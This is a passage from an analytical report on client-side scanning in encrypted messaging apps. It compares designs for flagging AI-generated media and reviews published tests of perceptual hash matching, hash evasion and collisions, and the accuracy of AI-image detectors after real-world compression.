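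They concede that a government might coerce the people who keep the list and that some insiders may be untrustworthy. They also accept that a regulator with wider responsibilities might use the list, legally but covertly, to look for other material such as terrorist images, that people can make harmless pictures that trigger a match, and that offenders can modify their own apps to defeat the check. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In 2021 NCMEC sent 102,842 reports to Britain's National Crime Agency, which referred 20,038 of them to local police. More than 6,500 people were arrested or attended voluntarily for questioning over child abuse offences that year, but the available data do not show how many of those cases depended on a report.

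The two main safeguards, auditing the list of files and human review, would be weaker for synthetic media. Nobody could compile, let alone audit, a list of all AI-generated files. Human review works for child abuse images because a trained moderator can usually recognise one. But a moderator who watched the candidate video might not be able to tell whether AI had made it, and could not tell from the file whether the candidate had really withdrawn.

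### Four designs for synthetic media

If the app on the 300 phones checks every video for signs of AI generation, how much it discloses depends on what it does with the result.

| Design | What leaves the phone | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on the recipient's phone | Nothing | That recipient |
| Label added by the sender's app | The label, inside the encrypted message | The sender and the recipients |
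| Block on sending | Nothing | The sender |
| Report to the service or the state | The result, the account's identity and often the file | The company, its reviewers and perhaps the police |

In its simplest form, the recipient's warning passes Muffett's one-bit test and counts as local processing for Knodel and colleagues. It stops being local if the phone has to fetch a stored provenance record or consult a watermark company's server. Bugs remain a danger because the check must open files from strangers. Whoever issues the updates also still decides what triggers a warning. A wrong warning on a campaign's honest translation would do the campaign some harm, but people could still watch the video. Muffett sees the main future danger as governments demanding that such features keep records or send signals off the phone.

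The company also learns nothing from a label added by the sender's app, provided that the label stays inside the encryption and does not recognisably change the size of the upload. Recipients, however, learn that the sender retouched a portrait, and perhaps with what tool, when she may have chosen to share only the portrait. If she cannot refuse the label, Abelson and colleagues' complaint that the device acts against its owner applies. The label is also weak evidence, because the person who made the candidate video could modify the app to leave it out. Once people expected labels, an unlabelled fake might look more genuine.

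Blocking a file can pass the one-bit test and still harm the sender more than labeling it would. The server could infer that the files it receives have passed the check, but this would reveal little about any one of them. The app would stop the sender from sharing her file, perhaps by mistake, and she could hardly appeal without showing it to the company. Control of the list or model matters most with blocking, because changing either would change whose messages are blocked. WeChat already filters images that its users send, though its operator can do this on a server.

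A report fails the one-bit test, and all the objections apply to it. Cryptography can restrict disclosure to items that match, but it cannot ensure that the list is honest or that a match is correct. With an AI-content detector, even correct results would be a problem. Imagine that people send a billion pictures and videos in a day, and that AI generated one in twenty. A perfect detector would produce 50 million reports, the great majority probably about lawful files, whereas a false positive rate of 0.01% would add only about 95,000. Scheffler and Mayer, who set out to review the field evenhandedly, do not believe that any system that discloses users' encrypted content is yet trustworthy enough to deploy. (A recipient who chooses to report a message does not raise the same objection, since she already has the content and can show it to others.)

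### Function creep

Function creep occurs when a system built for one purpose is used for others that its users did not agree to. The argument that scanning would lead to function creep combines facts about software with predictions about governments.

The facts are fairly well established. A hash-matching program looks for whatever hashes it receives, and researchers have trained hashing systems to perform a hidden second task. A company can replace one image model with another in a routine update, since both take a picture and produce a score. Scanning stored files as well as sent ones, or text as well as pictures, would take more programming but no new invention. The same is true of turning a local warning into a report. Outsiders who studied the app closely might notice the change, although Levy and Robinson point out that the extra traffic could look like an ordinary message.

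A program that reads Content Credentials is harder to repurpose than one that analyses the content itself. It cannot recognise a protest, because it reads only the metadata that a tool or camera has recorded. It could still single out files from a particular signer, and a government that controlled the list of trusted signers could remove a human rights group from it.

The claim that someone would make such changes is a political prediction. To support it, Abelson and colleagues cite the EU's early interest in scanning for terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. In the journal version of *Bugs in our pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) expect that courts may order scanners to block intimate images shared without consent, and that copyright owners may then sue to have their own material blocked. They acknowledge that blocking intimate images could spare victims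 further harm. Their prediction is more plausible because an extension with a good reason behind it is hard to oppose.

EU institutions and Britain's Online Safety Act have set limits on compulsory scanning, which suggests that lawmakers would restrain it, but these limits are weaker evidence of what lawmakers would do if every phone already contained a scanner. Levy and Robinson write that they know of no law by which a repressive state could force a foreign body such as NCMEC to add an image to its list. That state could still put pressure on a messaging company with staff or customers in the country.

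A scanner for synthetic media would have a very broad purpose from the start. A list of known child abuse images is finite, and possessing them is a crime in many countries. The category "AI-generated" includes satire, translated speeches and holiday pictures with a stranger removed, and most of this material is lawful. No list could hold all of it, so a model would have to examine every picture.

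A scanner that looked only for unlawful synthetic media would have to interpret the content of each file. To distinguish an unlawful video of a candidate from a harmless clip, it would probably need to recognise her face and process the meaning of her words. The same software could be used to identify dissidents and monitor what they say. Abelson and colleagues thought that even a scanner for child abuse images would lead to demands for face recognition, because NCMEC also looks for missing children.

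### Legal safeguards

Levy and Robinson think the legal and policy problems are probably harder than the technical ones, but solvable. A statute can restrict scanning to one kind of material, require independent audits and punish other uses.

Such limits do not stop people who ignore the law, including criminals, foreign intelligence services and abusive partners. They also depend on future governments keeping them. Abelson and colleagues recall the EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006, which made telecoms companies store records of customers' communications until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2014. In the United States, officials interpreted the PATRIOT Act to allow bulk collection of records of domestic phone calls. These cases show that courts can correct an excessive power, but that doing so may take years. Courts would find a secret list particularly hard to supervise.

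Scanning would also weaken cost as a restraint on surveillance. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which gives investigators a reason to choose their targets carefully. Once every phone contains a scanner, searching for one more item costs almost nothing. Requiring a warrant before the scanner runs would make searches somewhat selective again, and Abelson and colleagues consider this more consistent with human rights law than scanning everyone. They still object to installing dormant scanners on all phones, because an attacker could exploit one without a warrant.

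One country's safeguards also don't cover a messaging app's users in other countries. Abelson and colleagues expect companies to eventually give in to demands from countries where they have staff or substantial sales. If the members of the candidate's group lived in several countries, their phones might have to use different lists.

The Internet Society examined one national safeguard, Britain's accreditation of scanning technology. It argues that accuracy in a test is not enough, because a system that produces more errors than the police can handle does not work in practice. REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm, evaluated government-funded prototypes against nine criteria, and as of February 2023 none met them. The Internet Society recommends that Ofcom refuse to accredit any client-side scanning.

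A local warning requires fewer legal restrictions because the app does not need to send the result anywhere. A statute could require the warning and prohibit the app from transmitting the result. Regulators could investigate breaches by testing the app with harmless files, whereas they would need access to illegal images to verify the contents of an abuse-image list.

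## Tests of matching against lists of known images

Researchers have measured how often perceptual hash matching misses listed images and how often it flags innocent ones. They have also tested whether someone who controls the list or the software could use the system to search for other content.

### How the threshold works

Most perceptual hashes turn an image into a fingerprint with a fixed number of bits, each 0 or 1. The phone counts the positions at which this fingerprint differs from a listed one. The image matches if the count is no higher than a threshold the system's designers chose. In a made-up example, the fingerprints have 16 bits and the list holds one image, a fake photograph of a candidate.

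| Image on the phone | Fingerprint | Bits that differ | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listed fake itself | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 | Match | Match |
| Recompressed copy of the fake | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 | Match | Match |
| Cropped copy of the fake | 1001 0110 1010 1100 | 5 | Missed | Match |
| Unrelated holiday photograph | 0011 0011 1100 0111 | 4 | No match | False match |

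The looser threshold catches the cropped copy but also flags the holiday photograph. No threshold classifies every row correctly, because the holiday photograph is closer to the listed image than the cropped copy is.

Real fingerprints are longer, which makes such coincidences rarer, but real lists are longer too, and every entry adds another chance of a false match. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, measured the effect for five hashes, including PDQ, a 256-bit hash published by Facebook. They compared 500,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public research collection, with a list of 100,000 others, then applied the error rates to the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017. PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at a threshold of 70 bits, 130 million at 85 and 1.6 billion at 90. Expanding the list to 500,000 entries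 raised PDQ's false positive rate at the 70-bit threshold from about 0.02% to 0.11%.

### Apple's 2021 proposal

Apple's plan to check iCloud photographs remains the most detailed design for private matching that a large company has published, although it did not cover messages. Apple (2021) described it in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. The phone would compute a 96-bit fingerprint of each photograph with a machine-learning model called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list of known child abuse images. Because of the encryption, the phone could not determine whether the photograph matched. It would put the result and a reduced copy of the photograph into an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload the voucher with the photograph.

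Apple's servers could open vouchers only after an account reached 30 matches, and then only the vouchers for matching photographs. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so Apple could not count the matches on an account with fewer than 30.

Apple compared 100 million innocent photographs with the real list and found three false matches. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. For safety, it assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photographs, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion.

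#### The arithmetic of the minimum count

If each photograph in a library of *n* has a probability *p* of matching falsely, the expected number of false matches is *np*. When *np* is small and the errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 false matches is roughly (*np*)³⁰ / 30!, where 30! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 30, about 2.7 × 10³².

At Apple's assumed rate of one false match per million photographs, a library of 100,000 would produce 0.1 false matches on average, so nearly one such library in ten would contain at least one. The chance of 30 or more false matches is less than one in 10⁶². Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on a security blog, explains that Apple chose the threshold of 30 by working backwards from a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it, using a library larger than any customer's. A fuller version of the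 calculation puts that library at nearly six million photographs.

The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent. People often take bursts of almost identical pictures, and a perceptual hash is supposed to give those pictures almost identical fingerprints. If one matched falsely, many of the others probably would too. The minimum number of matches therefore protects much better against scattered errors than against related ones.

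#### Collisions and withdrawal

NeuralHash was already present on Apple's devices, so outsiders could test it before the launch. According to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of press reports, a GitHub user published what appeared to be a working copy on 18 August. Within hours someone else announced a pair of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the published version was not the final one. The next day, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of unaltered ImageNet pictures with identical fingerprints.

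These collisions alone did not defeat Apple's system, which, as Educated Guesswork pointed out, also relied on a secret list, a second hash check and human reviewers. Wider criticism of the plan led Apple to pause and later withdraw it, but NeuralHash has stayed on the company's devices. Apple has not disclosed what NeuralHash now does there.

#### Labelling a single message

Apple wanted to find collections of abuse images, and a collector is likely to have more than 30. A label on the candidate video has to appear the first time it reaches a phone, so the minimum count has to be one. If the app waited for 30 matches, a member of the group could receive 29 known fakes without a warning.

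The number of wrong labels then depends directly on the error rate for a single image. At one false match per million, 4.5 billion images a day would produce 4,500 wrong labels, and at the rate Apple measured they would produce 135. Those numbers are low for a service with billions of users, but they depend on NeuralHash performing as well on chat images as it did in Apple's test. With PDQ's rate in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a list of 100,000 entries would produce about a million wrong labels a day.

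Apple's other safeguards also fit labelling poorly. It ran the second hash on its servers, where attackers could not examine it, but an encrypted messaging app would have to run it on the phone. Human review would require the company to see the picture, which a local warning avoids.

### Altered images that escape

Besides counting false matches, Jain and colleagues tested evasion, which means altering an image so that a check misses it but people still see the same thing. They tried this on 10,000 listed images for each of the five hashes. They succeeded with every image on four of the hashes and with all but one on the fifth.

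Loosening the threshold did not help much. Images then had to be altered somewhat more to avoid a match, though usually still only slightly, while the number of innocent images flagged rose far faster. Adding an altered copy to the list would often fail to catch the next one. When the researchers made 50 altered versions of the same image, the fingerprints differed from one another by about as much as the threshold.

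They also examined a minimum number of matches like Apple's. In their model, an offender sends 1,000 images, 100 of them illegal but altered, and an innocent user sends 1,000 legal ones. The system was about as likely to flag a given number of images from either person, because it caught altered illegal images hardly more often than it flagged legal ones. This result depends on the relatively high error rates of the hashes they tested and would be less discouraging at the rate Apple reported.

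*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. It found NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash for finding abuse images, all significantly robust. But *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) produced both evasions and false matches against PhotoDNA, with success rates close or equal to 100%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much the testers knew about the hash and how much they allowed a picture to change. For scanning on phones, tests that assume a well-informed attacker are more relevant, since every user has a copy of the program.

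#### Newer hashes and defences

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make evasion harder by training a new hash so that they could prove, not just test, that sufficiently small alterations would not defeat it. Services that want this protection have to replace the hash they already use.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added a defence called DualShield to eight existing machine-learning hashes. DualShield makes an imperceptible change to each image before publication, which moves its fingerprint to a safer position. When someone later uploads a possible copy, the system compares many slightly noisy versions of the two images and takes the majority result. Attackers who knew the hash and the defence evaded matching 11.8% of the time on average, down from 98.6%. For attackers without access to the hash's inner workings, the average fell from 20.6%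 to 1.3%. Unrelated images matched about as rarely as before, but some of the hashes became worse at recognising images with ordinary edits.

DualShield also has a mathematical guarantee, but only for alterations up to a size of about 0.3, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture. If those values run from 0 to 1, an alteration of that size spread evenly over a picture 224 pixels square would shift each value by less than 0.001. The guarantee therefore covers only very faint changes, and the evidence of resistance to larger ones comes from the tests.

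The defence suits a photo agency or a toolmaker, which can treat its images before anyone else has them. Fact-checkers list fakes that other people have already spread, so they could use only the repeated comparison. Sun and colleagues also assume that the platform runs this comparison and controls its randomness. If the comparison ran on the phone of someone trying to send a fake, that person could interfere with both the comparison and its randomness.

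Evasion is less of a concern when people only forward the candidate video. Their copies will differ from the original mainly through compression, cropping or an added caption, which perceptual hashes are supposed to tolerate.

### False matches between innocent pictures

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) computed NeuralHash fingerprints for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, without altering any to force a match. They found 12 pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. The first pair appeared after about 70,000 images, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion, to produce one by chance. Heavily blurred versions of the faces produced 270 such pairs, and pictures without people produced none.

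NeuralHash's 96-bit fingerprints of faces varied less than their length suggests. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 about half the time, whatever the other bits are. For the face photographs, 30 of the bits clearly favored one value, and many bits tended to change together. On these photographs, NeuralHash behaved like an ideal hash of only about 31 bits.

NeuralHash also missed many copies. The collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and NeuralHash gave different fingerprints to 64.7% of them. The researchers counted only identical fingerprints as matches. A looser rule would have missed fewer copies but produced more false matches. Apple reproduced all the results.

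PhotoDNA measures distance on a different scale. Raising its threshold from 150 to 175 reduced the share of copies it missed from 24.1% to 17.8%, but increased the number of false pairs from one to 32. In 2023, the European Commission told the EU's Parliament and Council that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that number to a 2019 report by one of the hash's creators, in which he does not explain how he arrived at it.

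Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that among 100 million face photographs, 5.46% would share a NeuralHash fingerprint with a different photograph. This counts matches between any two pictures in the collection, whereas a scanner compares a user's pictures only with those on the list. If a list held five million portraits like these, the same figures imply that about 0.3% of similar portraits would match falsely, which is still roughly 100,000 times the rate Apple measured. The celebrity photographs are mostly frontal and unusually alike, which probably explains much of the gap. The two researchers asked organisations that hold abuse images for an independent test on real data but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

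The harm a false match does to the user depends on how the system responds. If the phone reports the match, the company may suspend her account while it investigates. She can lose access to stored files and suffer damage to her reputation, even if the company later restores the account. Somebody could also trigger a report by sending her a harmless-looking picture made to collide with an image on the list.

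A local warning does not lead to an investigation, but a false match can still do harm. If a voter's photograph of a flooded polling station happened to match a listed fake, every recipient's phone would mark it as false. If the app also blocked listed images, the voter could not send it at all. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could try to cause such a match on purpose.

### Hidden second uses

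In two experiments, researchers tested whether somebody could give a scanner a second purpose that an inspection of the listed pictures would not reveal.

Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, asked whether a scanner could be used to watch a place. If the list contained entries that matched views of a certain room, phones would report photographs that visitors took there. The researchers used animal pictures in place of illegal ones and let an attacker control 5,000 of the list's 100,000 entries. These entries would still look like ordinary illegal images to a human curator.

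The tests covered four tourist sites and two rooms. When the attacker could visit the place beforehand, the system flagged 72% of the users' photographs with NeuralHash and 43% with PDQ. Rearranging the furniture or changing the lighting reduced the share flagged to about a third. A looser threshold helped the system recognise edited copies of the images it was supposed to find, but it helped the surveillance even more. Tightening NeuralHash's threshold enough to prevent the surveillance would have cut its detection of edited copies from 40% to 2%.

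The experiment allowed a false positive rate of 1%. On WhatsApp, that would mean 45 million wrongly flagged images a day, which a company would surely notice. According to Hooda and colleagues, Apple's design accepted only identical fingerprints, so the success rates apply to a looser system than the one Apple proposed.

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, studied an attacker who supplies the hashing model, for example an agency acting under a government mandate. They trained ten models, each to find copies of listed images and to recognise one person. The models typically flagged 67% of new photographs of their target, compared with about 1% for ordinary models, and found listed images as well as the ordinary models did. Adding a single entry to the list was enough to switch on the face recognition, and that entry looked like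 any other illegal image.

An auditor would have had trouble noticing the alteration. The altered models wrongly flagged about 2,774 of every million innocent pictures, compared with about 2,873 for the ordinary models. The altered models did not recognise the faces of people other than their targets, so a general test for face recognition would also have found little. Publishing a value that proves every phone has the same list would not reveal the alteration, because every phone would have the same list.

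Both schemes need phones to send flagged pictures to someone. An attacker would gain nothing if the phone only warned its user, although a later update could change that. A service could also avoid trained models and use a hash such as PDQ, whose fixed steps are public. An attacker could not hide a face recogniser in it, but could still add entries to the list that match pictures of a place.

### Lists of AI-generated fakes

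A list catches only known items, so the candidate video would pass on its first day, which might be long enough to affect the election. Generation tools make the problem worse. After fact-checkers list one video, its maker can generate another with the same announcement but a different room and lighting. The new version would also pass, because a perceptual hash compares only how images look.

A toolmaker could shorten the delay by listing each image as its system creates it. *DINOHash* presents an open-source hash for this kind of provenance check, which recognises AI-generated images without adding anything to them. The list would leave out images from tools whose makers do not take part. It would also be too large for a messaging app, since a billion PDQ fingerprints would take up 32 gigabytes. If PDQ's errors kept growing in proportion to the list, each innocent picture would match about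 two entries by accident. A list of that size would need a much more accurate hash and a server to hold it, and querying the server would raise the same privacy problem as fetching a stored provenance record.

Lists work better for the small number of fakes that many people forward. *Can WhatsApp benefit from debunked fact-checked stories to reduce misinformation?* (Reis et al., 2020) proposed that WhatsApp store on every phone the fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found false. The app would check each picture on the phone before sending it and after receiving it, so WhatsApp would not need to see the message. If a picture matched, the app would show a warning or prevent further forwarding.

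To estimate the benefit of matching, researchers collected images from more than 400 public political groups in Brazil and 4,200 in India around the national elections of 2018 and 2019. They used PDQ to find images that fact-checkers had examined, checked the matches by hand, and identified 135 false images from Brazil and 205 from India. In Brazil, 40.7% of shares of these images came after the first fact-check, compared with 82.2% in India. Excluding one Indian image shared more than 1,000 times, the Indian figure was 71.7%.

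A list this short avoids most of the problem with false matches. In the 2021 experiment by Jain and colleagues, PDQ's strictest threshold produced about ten false matches per listed image per day across all of WhatsApp. For 205 images, that would be about 2,000 wrong warnings a day among 4.5 billion pictures. The fingerprints would take up less than seven kilobytes. Because the fakes are already public, anyone could inspect the list, though this would make it easier for a fake's maker to check whether a new version would match.

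The percentages cover only images that fact-checkers had examined, so they do not show how much misinformation the system would stop. Fact-checkers tend to choose pictures that are already popular. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020) compared close to 20,000 images from Indian fact-checking sites with millions from WhatsApp and found roughly 200 that fact-checkers had rated false. Public political groups may also differ from private chats. Some people would forward a picture despite a warning, and every phone would need the updated list soon after a fact-check appeared.

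The Brazilian and Indian images also date from before generation tools were common. Reis and colleagues cite research showing that the most popular kind of visual misinformation was an old photograph presented in a false context. Matching against a list can detect such a photograph, but it cannot distinguish a false use from an honest one or from a fact-checker's copy with a correction written across it. A wholly invented scene is easier to label because every copy shows something that did not happen. The warning would still have to say that fact-checkers had found the image false, not that AI had made it.

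Reis and colleagues suggest, as an optional part of their proposal, that WhatsApp's owner could count matches and collect statistics on users who repeatedly send listed images. This would undo the proposal's privacy because the check would no longer be a local warning.

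## Tests of detectors on new AI-generated media

Unlike a list, an AI-content detector could catch the candidate video on its first day. The Indian and Chinese rules would probably require a detector if they applied to encrypted messages. Many detectors do very well on clean laboratory images, but most do much worse after the images have been shared through apps.

### What a detector learns

Researchers build a detector by showing a model many labeled real and generated images and adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. The detector then scores each new image, and the app flags any image whose score exceeds a threshold. As with hash matching, a looser threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real images.

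Some signs of AI generation are visible, such as duplicated fingers, but many are statistical patterns too fine for people to notice. Image generators often build a coarse version of a picture and enlarge it, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. *INSIGHT* (Bagaria, 2025), a study of detection at very low resolution, reviews research that found checkerboard patterns and repeated textures in the output of older generators. Diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, may leave uneven grain or blending errors at the edges of objects.

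Messaging apps shrink and recompress pictures to save data. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression keeps the broad shapes in each small block but rounds off the fine detail. *FAIR* (2026) compares compression to a low-pass filter, which lets gradual changes through and removes rapid ones. People barely notice the loss, but detectors rely largely on that detail. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Artifacts* that real and generated images become harder to tell apart with each further round of sharing and editing.

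On an encrypted service, the sender's app compresses a picture before encrypting it. A detector on the sender's phone could therefore examine the original file, which is better evidence than the compressed copy on a recipient's phone. But a sender who made a fake could tamper with the detector, and when someone forwards a picture, their phone usually has only a compressed copy.

### Images sent through real services

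In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) sent the same 20,000 real photographs and 40,000 images from eight generators through Facebook, X and Telegram. Telegram shrank any image taller than 800 pixels to that height and saved it at a JPEG quality of 85 out of 100. A 1,024-pixel square image would lose 39% of its pixels this way.

The researchers trained six detectors on unshared photographs and on images from two of the generators, then tested them on all eight. Averaging their results for each generator and each collection of photographs gives these figures for Telegram:

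| Detector | Fakes caught before sharing | Fakes caught after Telegram | Real photos flagged before sharing | Real photos flagged after Telegram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D | 93% | 92% | 3% | 4% |
| P2G | 91% | 55% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| R50-E2P | 85% | 62% | 2% | 6% |
| R50-ND | 79% | 70% | Under 1% | 2% |
| MISLNet | 61% | 62% | 2% | 33% |
| NPR | 60% | 8% | 1% | Under 1% |

NPR relies on the relationships between neighbouring pixels, and processing removed almost all of that evidence. CLIP-D builds on a large model already trained on ordinary pictures, and its own training included compressed images. MISLNet caught as many fakes as before, but only because it flagged more images overall, including a third of the real photographs. Facebook's processing was harsher than Telegram's, cutting the share of fakes that CLIP-D caught to 88% and raising the share of real photographs it flagged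 to 11%.

Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, but compression affects a picture in the same way whether or not the app then encrypts it. *TrueFake* did not cover WhatsApp, Signal or iMessage.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images two to six times each through eight services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and QQ, but pooled the results. Afterwards, 14 of 17 detectors caught fewer fakes. The share caught by SAFE fell from 98.3% to 0.9%. The best detector, DRCT-ConvB, fell only from 93.5% to 92.8% and wrongly flagged about 5% of the real images.

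*RealChain*, a dataset built by Liu and colleagues, also covers the changes users make to pictures between uploads. It contains 7,000 real photographs and 7,000 images from recent generators. Each went through a random chain of steps, which could include uploads and downloads on phones and computers, filters, stickers, cropping and screenshots. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images accepted. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

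The score of REM, a detector built by the team that ran the test, fell from 91.3% to 84.2%. The next best, DDA, fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the other eight ended between 49.8% and 58.0%. REM learns the boundaries of what real photographs look like instead of the traces of particular generators. Its developers also trained it on simulated chains of similar steps, which probably gave it an advantage in their test. Even so, the share of real photographs it wrongly flagged rose from 5.3% to 14.7%.

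DRCT's results show how much training matters. After Li and colleagues trained a version of it further on part of their own collection, it averaged 94% on their resent images. *RealChain* tested the model as its developers released it, on images from newer generators, and it scored 55.4%. A messaging company would probably have to keep retraining its detector on images like those its users send, but it cannot see what they send.

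None of these tests gives a separate figure for WhatsApp. Li and colleagues also left out Signal and iMessage, and Liu and colleagues say only that their chains pass through "PC applications" and "mobile applications". Tests on live services are rare, partly because the services' terms restrict automated access and uploads of AI-generated content (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*).

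### The best results of 2026

Some newer detectors perform much better on distorted images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with images from 42 generators. The organisers distorted half of the test images, applying up to five changes in a row, such as blurring and compression. They scored the entries by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. The winner reached 0.997 on undistorted images and 0.972 on distorted ones.

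The runner-up was almost as good, but its two models had 14 billion parameters in total, needed 78 gigabytes of memory and processed about two images a second on a data-centre processor. Another team kept its entry below 4 gigabytes by loading six models one at a time. The entry scored 0.860 on distorted images, and the team timed it on a data-centre processor, not a phone.

In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve existing detectors on 10,000 of the contest's images without retraining them. None had an AUC above 0.624. With thresholds that flagged 1% of real images, the best detector caught only 3.8% of the fakes. Tiny-LaDeDa, a model distilled from a larger one and small enough that it might suit a phone, had an AUC of 0.431, which means that it tended to give real images higher fake scores than generated ones.

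Compression may be becoming less of a problem for detectors than new generators. The balanced accuracy of a detector in *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) fell only from 92.8% to 90.4% when simulated JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 30. In *REALIS* (2026), by contrast, the average AUC of the tested detectors fell from about 0.86 on an ordinary test set to about 0.75 on a harder set of generators.

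The test closest to the case of the candidate video uses fakes that actually circulated. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, many of them from news events and misleading claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 1.6%. But it runs on Google's servers, so using it to check a private picture would mean sending the picture to Google.

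General-purpose models also rely on clues outside the picture. In 12 posts, cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's logo, and the text describing the claim, and the share these models caught fell by 45 percentage points on average. A messaging app could give its detector the caption, but the app would then be checking people's words as well as their pictures.

Mavali and colleagues tested four research detectors and a commercial one, and found that deliberate alteration lowers accuracy further. In their simulation, heavy but ordinary processing alone reduced the research detectors' average AUC from 0.875 to 0.666.

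All these tests used still images, so they do not measure how well a detector would work on the candidate video or on a cloned voice in its soundtrack.

### How many flags would be wrong

When fakes are rare, about half of even an accurate detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose people send one billion images a day, 1% of them synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of the synthetic images but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It would correctly flag 9.5 million of the 10 million synthetic images and wrongly flag 9.9 million of the 990 million real ones, so 51% of its flags would be wrong.

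The share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + *ds*], where *s* is the share of images that are synthetic, *d* is the share of synthetic images that the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. The table keeps the same billion images and changes only the detector. Its last two rows use measured results.

| Detector | Fakes caught | False positive rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are wrong |
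|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 95% | 1% | 9.5 million | 9.9 million | 51% |
| Illustrative | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 million | 990,000 | 9% |
| Illustrative | 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 million | 99,000 | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Yu and colleagues | 60% | 1.6% | 6 million | 15.5 million | 72% |
| REM after sharing, from Liu and colleagues | 83% | 14.7% | 8.3 million | 146 million | 95% |

Lowering the false positive rate reduces the share of wrong flags far more than catching the last few fakes does. Even if the first detector caught every fake, 50% of its flags would still be wrong.

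The measured rates might not hold for ordinary chats, where most pictures are not news photographs. Gemini's 1.6% is also based on only ten photographs, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need a much larger test, with no mistakes on about 30,000 real photographs.

The harm from 9.9 million false flags depends on what the app does with flagged images. If it shows a local warning, recipients can still open the picture, and many will know the warning is wrong because the picture shows their own family or they can ask the sender. But people who often see wrong warnings may start to ignore correct ones. If the app blocked flagged images, 9.9 million real pictures a day would not arrive.

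If the app reported these pictures, the company would receive 19.4 million a day, about half of them real. At 1,000 pictures per reviewer per day, it would need 19,400 reviewers, who might not correct many of the mistakes. Li and colleagues also tested 192 people who, before any practice, recognised 47% of re-sent fakes showing everyday life and 23% of those showing subjects such as war, disasters and politics.

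A public platform can reduce the effect of individual errors by combining many results. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that ran in a data centre on millions of posts a day, all with more than 500 views. The platform added up the results for each creator and showed some users fewer posts from creators who posted too much AI-generated content. An encrypted service could do this only if phones sent it their results.

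### Photographs that phones process with AI

Many phone photographs are partly real and partly synthetic, though the base-rate example treats every image as one or the other. By default, a modern phone combines several exposures into one picture, then removes noise and sharpens detail, often with machine-learning models. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) warns that some phones now use generative AI for digital zoom and night photography, and that it can invent content. For example, a zoomed photograph of a distant sign might show letters that are not on the sign.

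Detectors often make mistakes on phone photographs, although AI processing may not be the reason. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper on what counts as a "real" image, reports that most of the detectors tested lost accuracy on unprocessed files from iPhones. Von Stryk and Keuper ran their twelve detectors on 9,115 smartphone photographs (only 738 for one slow detector), using thresholds set on the contest's images. Individual detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs as fake.

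Most of those photographs came from older phones, and almost none from models released since 2021. Two detectors flagged more photographs from phones with heavy AI processing than from phones with none, four flagged fewer, and six showed no clear difference. The detectors' training and thresholds seem to explain more of the errors than AI processing does. *SSAFE* (2026) supports this view. On a test set that included recent smartphone photographs, its detector accepted between 29.7% and 98.3% of real images, depending on the collection used to train it.

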